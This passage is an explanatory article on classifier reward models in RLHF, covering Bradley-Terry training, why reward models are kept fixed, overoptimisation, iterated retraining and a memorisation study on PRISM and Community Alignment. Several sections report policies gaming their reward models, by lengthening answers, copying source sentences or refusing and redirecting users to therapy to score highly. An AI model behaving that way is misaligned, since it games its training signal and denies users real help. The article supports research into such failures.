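# Why fixed classifier reward models generalise poorly to new kinds of preference, and what has been proposed instead

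## How a classifier reward model learns a preference and why it then stays fixed

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs, so that training can steer that model towards outputs people prefer. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because much of what makes an answer good, such as tact, clarity and a sensible amount of caution, cannot be calculated with a formula or checked against an answer key. People can still compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns from many of these choices, then estimates which unread answers people would prefer.

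The default reward model is a classifier, which is a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) with a new output layer that returns one number per answer. Papers also call it a discriminative, scalar or Bradley-Terry reward model. Developers normally train it once, then keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed while they use its scores to train the chatbot. It therefore learns what a good answer is from one set of choices, made by particular people about particular answers under particular instructions. If the people, answers or instructions change, the scores can be wrong without looking any different.

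### RLHF in three steps

Classifier reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Modern developers combine RLHF with other training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. They use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

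*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the procedure to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers. They also ranked four to nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings and then scored answers from policies with up to 175 billion parameters.

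A reward model scores the policy's outputs during training because people are too slow to judge them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between short video clips. They judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. To train a policy that continues stories in a cheerful tone, they needed 5,000 human comparisons, while the reward model scored two million continuations.

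### From choices to a score

A language model converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state. An output layer normally turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and trained the network to return a single number, $r(x,y)$. The replacement is usually a linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Ziegler and colleagues started these weights at random values and then trained them on comparisons between answers.

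Nobody tells the model what the number should be. The link to the data is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an option that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

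Training minimises the log loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. Each training step pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, with a force equal to the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome. If the winner already leads by 2, the force is 0.12. If the winner trails by 2, it is 0.88.

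This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and is not evidence that the answer is good.

For a worked case, take one prompt with a short answer A and a long answer B, and suppose that 70% of raters prefer B. Write $\Delta$ for B's score minus A's. The average loss on the pair is

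$$-0.7\,\ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$. A model flexible enough to fit the pair thus ends up with $\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. It ranks B first, agrees with 70% of the raters, and has a log loss of 0.61. No other gap does better, because the raters themselves disagree.

The policy $\pi$ then learns to maximise its average score minus a charge:

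$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over the answers the policy writes. The second term therefore penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One of several reasons Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the range of answers where $r$ is valid.

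Zhao shows that the policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Optimisation can therefore greatly magnify a modest preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of B over A by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A policy that started out writing A and B equally often would now write A about once in 4,800 tries. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves towards it, so the output does not preserve the raters' 70/30 split.

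### What a comparison leaves out

The label on a pair shows which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Answer B may have won because it was long or because it contained a warning that A lacked. Zhao gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. This choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers. Many comparisons narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of answer they cover.

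*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training loss is a single average over the whole dataset. If the preferred responses tend to be detailed or polite, the model may give detail and politeness more weight on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. This shortcut does not increase the training loss, because detail and politeness predict the labels in the training data.

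Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a policy to write summaries. They told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so rewarding accuracy reinforces it. The other is that labelers can check for copying very quickly, and those who mostly did that were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The comparisons alone cannot show which explanation is right.

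### Why the weights stay fixed

*ENCORE* (2025) defines RLHF as including a trained reward model whose parameters stay constant while the policy changes. In an early system, Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting human choices and refitting the reward model while the agent learned. Ziegler and colleagues tried both fixed and retrained reward models. For summarisation, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and labelers preferred the resulting summaries about two-thirds of the time over those from a run whose reward model was trained only on the original policy's outputs. For story continuations, the two approaches performed equally well.

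Although continuous updating produced better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues advised against it. A bug in any part of the system broke the whole training process, and the parts were hard to debug separately. By the time they identified a careless labeler, they had already trained the reward model on some of that labeler's choices. They recommended working in batches: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy "with r frozen", then collecting comparisons on the new policy and repeating. Human labels are expensive, so the batches are few. Ouyang and colleagues also note that the cycle can be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

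A fixed reward also gives the policy a stable target. Christiano and colleagues' reward kept changing, so they used only reinforcement-learning algorithms that tolerate such changes. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, freezes its judge on the ground that a shifting reward makes it harder to tell which behaviour earned the credit and can destabilise training. Freezing the judge is also an experimental control, because any improvement must then come from the policy. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider it computationally prohibitive to retrain the whole reward model at every iteration.

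These reasons for keeping the reward model fixed are practical, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a trend towards updating the reward model and the policy together. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the two, using a simulator to supply the choices that people would otherwise make. It reports that earlier algorithms of this type lost their gains after some number of batches, and that its own algorithm needed a modified policy update to avoid this.

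Huang and colleagues update the reward model with less computation by freezing the language model inside it and training only the scoring layer and a small module that takes in the policy's current hidden states. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, by 5.2% to 8.0%. The training pairs consist of the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. Because the method uses no new human choices, it can help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but not with changes in what people want.

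### New answers, new criteria, new people

How well a fixed reward model generalises depends on what has changed. In the mildest case, only the prompts or answers are new, and raters would still apply the same criterion. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) isolates this case by training on comparisons from one source and testing on another source in the same broad category, such as helpfulness. The sources differ in their prompts, response style or dataset quirks. RLHF also produces new answers, because the policy changes as it learns. A policy optimised hard enough against the reward model can find bad answers that score well, which is called overoptimisation. In principle, a good enough reward model could handle all these changes, because a single ranking remains correct throughout.

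A new criterion can reverse the correct ranking of two answers that the model has already seen. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When a user asks for something dangerous, labelers following these two instructions can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

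New people have their own criteria, which may not be written down anywhere. One response is to train a separate reward model for each known group. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that this assumes a fixed and finite list of groups, but preferences shift with culture, expertise and long use of a system, and new annotators may not resemble any group on the list.

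Some evidence suggests that reward models can predict the preferences of people they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out, against 72.4% on the labelers used for training. The drop is small, and neither figure could have been much higher, because the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the labelers had all been selected with the same screening test and given the same detailed instructions, so they had good reason to agree. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well reward models transfer between people with opposed tastes.

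The pair of answers from before shows what opposed tastes do. Suppose the fitted model, with its gap of 0.85 in favour of the long answer B, meets a group in which 80% prefer the short answer A. It still ranks B first, so it is right 20% of the time. Its log loss is

$$-0.8\,\ln 0.3 - 0.2\,\ln 0.7 \approx 1.03$$

A model fitted to this group would have a loss of 0.50 and an accuracy of 80%. With no model, giving both answers the same score would produce a loss of 0.69, and the fixed model does worse than that for this group. More comparisons from the original raters would not help, because they would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise.

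### Why one score cannot serve two criteria

A reward model that receives the prompt and the answer but not the criterion averages exactly 50% accuracy over two opposed criteria, however it learned its scores. Suppose brevity ranks answer A above answer B, and thoroughness ranks B above A. The model produces the same two scores, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, under both criteria, so whichever answer scores higher, the ranking is right under one criterion and wrong under the other. Breaking a tie with a coin flip also gives 50% on average. A larger network or dataset would not change this, because the model still would not receive the criterion that determines the correct ranking.

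The 50% figure applies to pairs on which the criteria conflict, with both criteria counting equally. If they conflict on a share $d$ of all pairs, the best possible average accuracy is $1 - d/2$, so a conflict on 40% of pairs caps it at 80%. If one criterion applies nine times in ten, a scorer that always follows it gets 90% of the conflicting cases right, but it gets every conflicting case wrong when the other criterion applies.

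Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", which can include the criterion and the rater's identity. A model that gives each answer a single score has to merge all the hidden cases. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, Bradley-Terry training does this by ranking answers according to their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives.

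Borda count measures how often an answer wins, not how much it matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. With invented numbers, if the information is a nuisance worth −1 to 80% of users and is worth +10 to the other 20%, including it brings an average benefit of +1.2 per user. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include it. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the 20% who chose differently the same as raters who made a mistake.

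### Two meanings of "static"

A reward model may be called "static" because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains, or because it has no input for specifying which preference applies. Either property can occur without the other, but the reward model behind InstructGPT had both, as do most classifiers like it, which is probably why discussions tend to conflate them.

A classifier with fixed weights can still take instructions, because it is built on a language model. A developer can put a description $c$ of the criterion in the prompt and obtain a score $r(x,c,y)$ that varies with $c$. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites one such classifier, built by Cai and colleagues in 2024, which uses different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for preference data from different domains. The 50% limit does not apply to such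 a model, but whether it ranks answers correctly under a criterion absent from its training has to be tested.

Conversely, a model's weights can change throughout training even though it has no such input, as in the reward models of Christiano and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. Each update gives these models a new ranking, but they have only one at a time. Retraining can move a model from one criterion to another, but it cannot make the model serve two users who want opposite things at the same time.

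Generative reward models, which write their verdict as text, can also have frozen weights. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a policy together with a generator of rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer), but keeps the language model that applies the rubrics frozen throughout. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) likewise keeps a small judge model frozen over 500 policy updates. In both systems, the rubrics still change from one phase to the next.

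Frozen generative judges also have trouble with new answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges of short stories, froze them, and used them to train story-writing policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set at every model size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. With one of the reasoning judges, the policy's quality rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The ratings are themselves estimates from a larger frozen model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs.

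## Retraining as the outputs change: Anthropic's weekly updates

When a policy starts producing new kinds of answers, its developers can collect human comparisons of those answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic did this roughly weekly for about five weeks while developing an early chatbot.

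Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models of 52 billion parameters, choosing between two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that their own judgments matched the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

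The answers came from three successive sources. At first, workers talked to a model that imitated a helpful assistant but had not been trained with RLHF. They then talked to a version that wrote several answers, usually 16, and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. Finally, they talked to policies trained with RLHF. The last column of the table shows how accurate the final reward model, which was trained on all the data, was on held-out comparisons from each source.

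| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Highest-scoring of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Reward models become less accurate as the answers improve. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested reward models only on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that their scores are closer together, and that the training data contained few of them. New comparisons can fix the shortage of data, so Bai and colleagues collected them in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, and trained each new reward model on both old and new comparisons. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they gave workers several versions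 of the policy at once.

Anthropic's researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness to check that the gain did not come merely from having more data. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers help more than further comparisons of early ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating in particular, because a third of the mixture came from the simpler method of picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

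### Why training a policy creates new inputs for its reward model

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the initial policy's outputs, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. A dataset of 44,000 comparisons, or 88,000 answers, would contain about nine answers of this kind, so the data would hardly show whether the extra point is deserved. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of this kind of answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would make up more than two-thirds of the outputs.

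*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited data from the initial policy would not generally solve this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly has to make errors somewhere, and training puts them where they add least to the loss on the answers in the dataset. Once the policy produces different answers, a different trade-off between errors would be better.

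Bai and colleagues tested for the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy to raise its score from the first model and used the second only as a check. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's average scores were higher than the second's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share, and they probably share many because they were trained on halves of the same dataset.

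In the same experiments, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one for much of training. The researchers explain this by considering a small policy change of size $\varepsilon$. The reward changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, because the initial policy was not already at a peak of the reward. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the initial policy, so it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the KL divergence.

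This relation concerns only the reward model's score. When crowdworkers compared versions of the final policy, the improvement was significantly smaller than the scores had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts the researchers had used to calculate the scores.

### Overoptimisation

Tracing how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect score would take a great many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed during optimisation.

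The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

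$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The $\alpha$ term describes the initial gain, and the $\beta$ term describes the growing damage. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The second formula, for reinforcement learning, peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

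They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

With a larger proxy, the policy can move further before the gold score falls. In reinforcement learning, this is because $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ stayed about the same. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for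 the effect of dataset size, so a developer cannot use their formulas to work out how many labels to buy.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. In this experiment the penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

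### What repeated retraining gains

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

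The last term is the gain over a single round. It grows with the logarithm of $k$, so at a fixed distance, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining reduces only the damage described by $\beta$, not the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model, which Gao and colleagues associate with $\alpha$.

These assumptions are generous, because they imply that $k$ rounds, each run to its own peak, would raise the best attainable gold score $k$-fold, without limit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion to provide the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences.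 Most of the methods they compared improved little after the third round, and all of them left a small gap between proxy and gold scores.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. With four equal batches, this means training on one, then two, then three, then four batches, for a total of ten. Training on only the newest batch each time would total four, but it produced worse policies. Averaging the old and new reward models took less compute than retraining on all the data, but with the smaller reward models it did not work as well.

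Restarting from the initial policy in each round was the most reliable choice, although it discarded the previous round's policy training. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model therefore does not necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse reward model. The models were very small by current standards, and the alternatives to restarting were more competitive with the larger of the two reward-model sizes.

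### Updating without new human labels

Several methods try to adapt the reward model using only old comparisons and the policy's unlabelled answers. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the initial policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a comparison between a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ gets the weight

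$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the initial policy to write the winner and three times as likely to write the loser, the comparison gets a weight of six. This calculation requires the initial policy's probabilities, which are not available when the answers come from unknown models.

On a summarisation task, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with this method and 62.9% with ordinary RLHF, as scored by a gold reward model. The reweighting may explain only a small part of the gain. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised all weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the initial one. In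 a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

MetaRM, which Dou, Liu and colleagues present in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025), starts from a different symptom. After reinforcement learning, the reward model gave nearly equal scores to different answers to the same prompt. MetaRM tries to spread the scores out again while keeping them consistent with the original human choices. Each training step has four parts:

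1. Take several answers that the current policy wrote to each of a batch of prompts, and calculate $J$, which measures how far apart the reward model's scores for them are.
2. Make a temporary copy of the weights and move it in the direction that increases $J$: $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$.
3. Calculate the usual preference loss $L$ on a batch of the original human comparisons, using the temporary weights $\theta'$.
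4. Apply the resulting gradient to the original weights: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - a \nabla L(\theta')$, where $a$ is the learning rate.

This makes the reward model learn more from the human comparisons that also help it distinguish between the policy's new answers. Dou and colleagues repeated the whole cycle for several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate on helpfulness against the model before RLHF was 39% in the first round, then 62%, 73% and 67% in the next three. On summaries, it peaked at 78% in the fourth round and fell to 72% in the fifth. The best helpfulness policy beat one from ordinary RLHF in 65% of comparisons and lost in 5%, and human judges gave similar results. Each evaluation used 100 prompts, and choosing the best of several rounds makes the method look somewhat better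 than it is.

$J$ depends on the size of the difference between two scores but not on its direction, so a reward model can increase $J$ by becoming more confident in a wrong ranking. Only the original comparisons provide information about which answer is better, and MetaRM was about as accurate as a normally trained model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. Scores should also sometimes be nearly equal, because a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike late in training, as Huang and colleagues note.

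Other methods use the reward model's own scores as labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* adds a second output that estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score well above this estimate become positive examples, those that score well below it become negative ones, and training pushes the two groups further apart. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chatbot prompts, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%. These gains are modest, though the method needs no other labels. However, an answer that the reward model overrates will tend to become a positive example, so an update can strengthen the mistake that the policy is exploiting.

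Researchers have also extended this approach to written rubrics, updating them as the policy's outputs change. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates a policy and a rubric generator in every training step, rewarding the generator for criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* switches to training the generator only when the rewards no longer distinguish between the policy's answers.

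### New criteria and new raters

All these methods help a reward model apply a known criterion to unfamiliar answers, but a new criterion needs its own labels. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness, the models' accuracy on harmlessness was far below the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained only on harmlessness also scored far below 50% on helpfulness. Anthropic's weekly updates contained no red-teaming comparisons, so they could not have taught a reward model to judge harmlessness if it couldn't already.

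Anthropic's reward model had already learned both criteria from the earlier data. The researchers suggest that such a model in effect identifies the kind of request, then scores the answer to suit. This is possible because a request for help with a bank robbery looks different from a request for help with an essay. But the prompt may not distinguish between two users with opposite tastes, since they can send the same one.

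Even a criterion with plenty of labels can have gaps that more data of the same kind would not fill. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed how they had collected the harmlessness data. Workers always chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. A policy could get a very high score just by refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, but the researchers recommended that future work ask workers to choose the best reply instead.

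A change of raters also causes problems, because keeping all the old comparisons works well only while the old preferences still apply. In the earlier example, 70% of the original raters prefer the long answer B and 80% of a new group prefer the short answer A. If the original raters supplied Anthropic's first 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and the new group supplied the last 22,000, about 61% of the pooled choices on such pairs would favour B, so the retrained model would still rank B first. The new group would have to supply more than 40% of the comparisons to reverse the ranking, and the model would then be wrong for most of the original raters.

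Updating the reward model on its own scores would make it fit the new group's preferences less well. The model starts with B ahead by 0.85, so the update treats B as the positive example and increases its lead. If the lead reached 2, the log loss for the new group would rise from 1.03 to 1.73.

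## What reward models memorise from two preference datasets

A reward model can fit its training comparisons by learning rules that also hold for other answers, or by learning details that help only with those comparisons. To try to distinguish the two for each comparison, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained many classifier reward models on overlapping parts of two datasets. They then compared how well the models predicted a person's choice when it was in their training data and when it was not.

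### Two datasets built to record disagreement

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered two-thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then supplied two answers at each later turn. The researchers told the models to write at most 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues extracted about 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM.

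Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced the second dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They argue that recruiting varied raters is not enough if the raters have to choose between similar answers. When they sampled four answers from the same model, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

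The variety of answers in a preference dataset affects what a model can learn from it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's comparisons in favour of traditional values, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The trained model beat the original on that criterion only 56% of the time, but this rose to 81% when they replaced PRISM's answers with more varied ones.

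Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At each turn, a person picked the best of four answers from one Llama model. Verhoeven and colleagues used a demographically balanced English subset, with about 770 people from India and the United States. Pairing each chosen answer with the three rejected ones turned 45,800 choices into about 137,000 pairs.

### Measuring memorisation by leaving data out

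Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that including an example in the training data makes to a model's performance on that example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used it to separate text that a model reproduces only because it saw one particular document from text that it could have learned from many. For a preference pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, it is

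$$\text{average } P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) \text{ when trained on the pair} \;-\; \text{average } P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) \text{ when not}$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The measure uses probabilities instead of counting correct rankings, so a pair that goes from 0.55 to 0.95 counts as partly memorised even though the model ranks it correctly both times.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different subset, so that every pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They held out all of a person's pairs together, because a model might otherwise predict a missing choice from the same person's other choices. Their measure of memorisation therefore includes what a model learns about a person from their other conversations, as well as what it learns from the pair itself.

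Three invented pairs show how the measure behaves:

| The rater's choice | Average probability, trained on the pair | Average probability, pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long answer over a short one | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A short answer over a long one | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One side of a political dispute | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The first and last pairs have the same memorisation, although the models predict one well and the other hardly better than chance. The researchers therefore analysed all three quantities. In the real data, most pairs resembled the first row, and high memorisation was rare.

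All the reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained them for three passes over the data to bring out memorisation, although held-out accuracy was best after one. By the end of the third pass, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer would normally stop training earlier, so these models probably memorised more than the same models would if trained for actual use.

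### Which properties of a pair predict memorisation

The researchers used software and other language models to annotate each answer with 84 features. Nine describe the answer's length, vocabulary and complexity, and 28 describe its emotional tone. Others cover its politeness, the type of statement it makes, whether it complies with or refuses the request, and whether it flatters the user. The researchers also took from the datasets how strongly the rater preferred the winning answer, which model wrote each answer, and the rater's background.

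For each pair, they subtracted the loser's feature values from the winner's. A small neural network then learned to predict the reward models' performance from these differences. They measured its success with $R^2$, the share of the variation between pairs that it explains:

| What the network predicted | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on pairs in the training data | 0.56 | 0.63 |
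| Performance on held-out pairs | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

More than 60% of the variation in memorisation is therefore unexplained. Some of it must be noise, since each held-out average comes from only five models.

To see which features mattered, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which split the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each feature. For example, if the average predicted memorisation is 0.10 and one pair's is 0.35, the SHAP values might be +0.15 for the rater's strong preference, +0.12 for the model that wrote the answer, and −0.02 for length. The next table gives the average size of the contributions, ignoring sign, for the groups of features that matter most here.

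| Group of features | Dataset | Pairs in training | Held-out pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | PRISM | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| | Community | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Which model wrote the answers | PRISM | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Rater's background | PRISM | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
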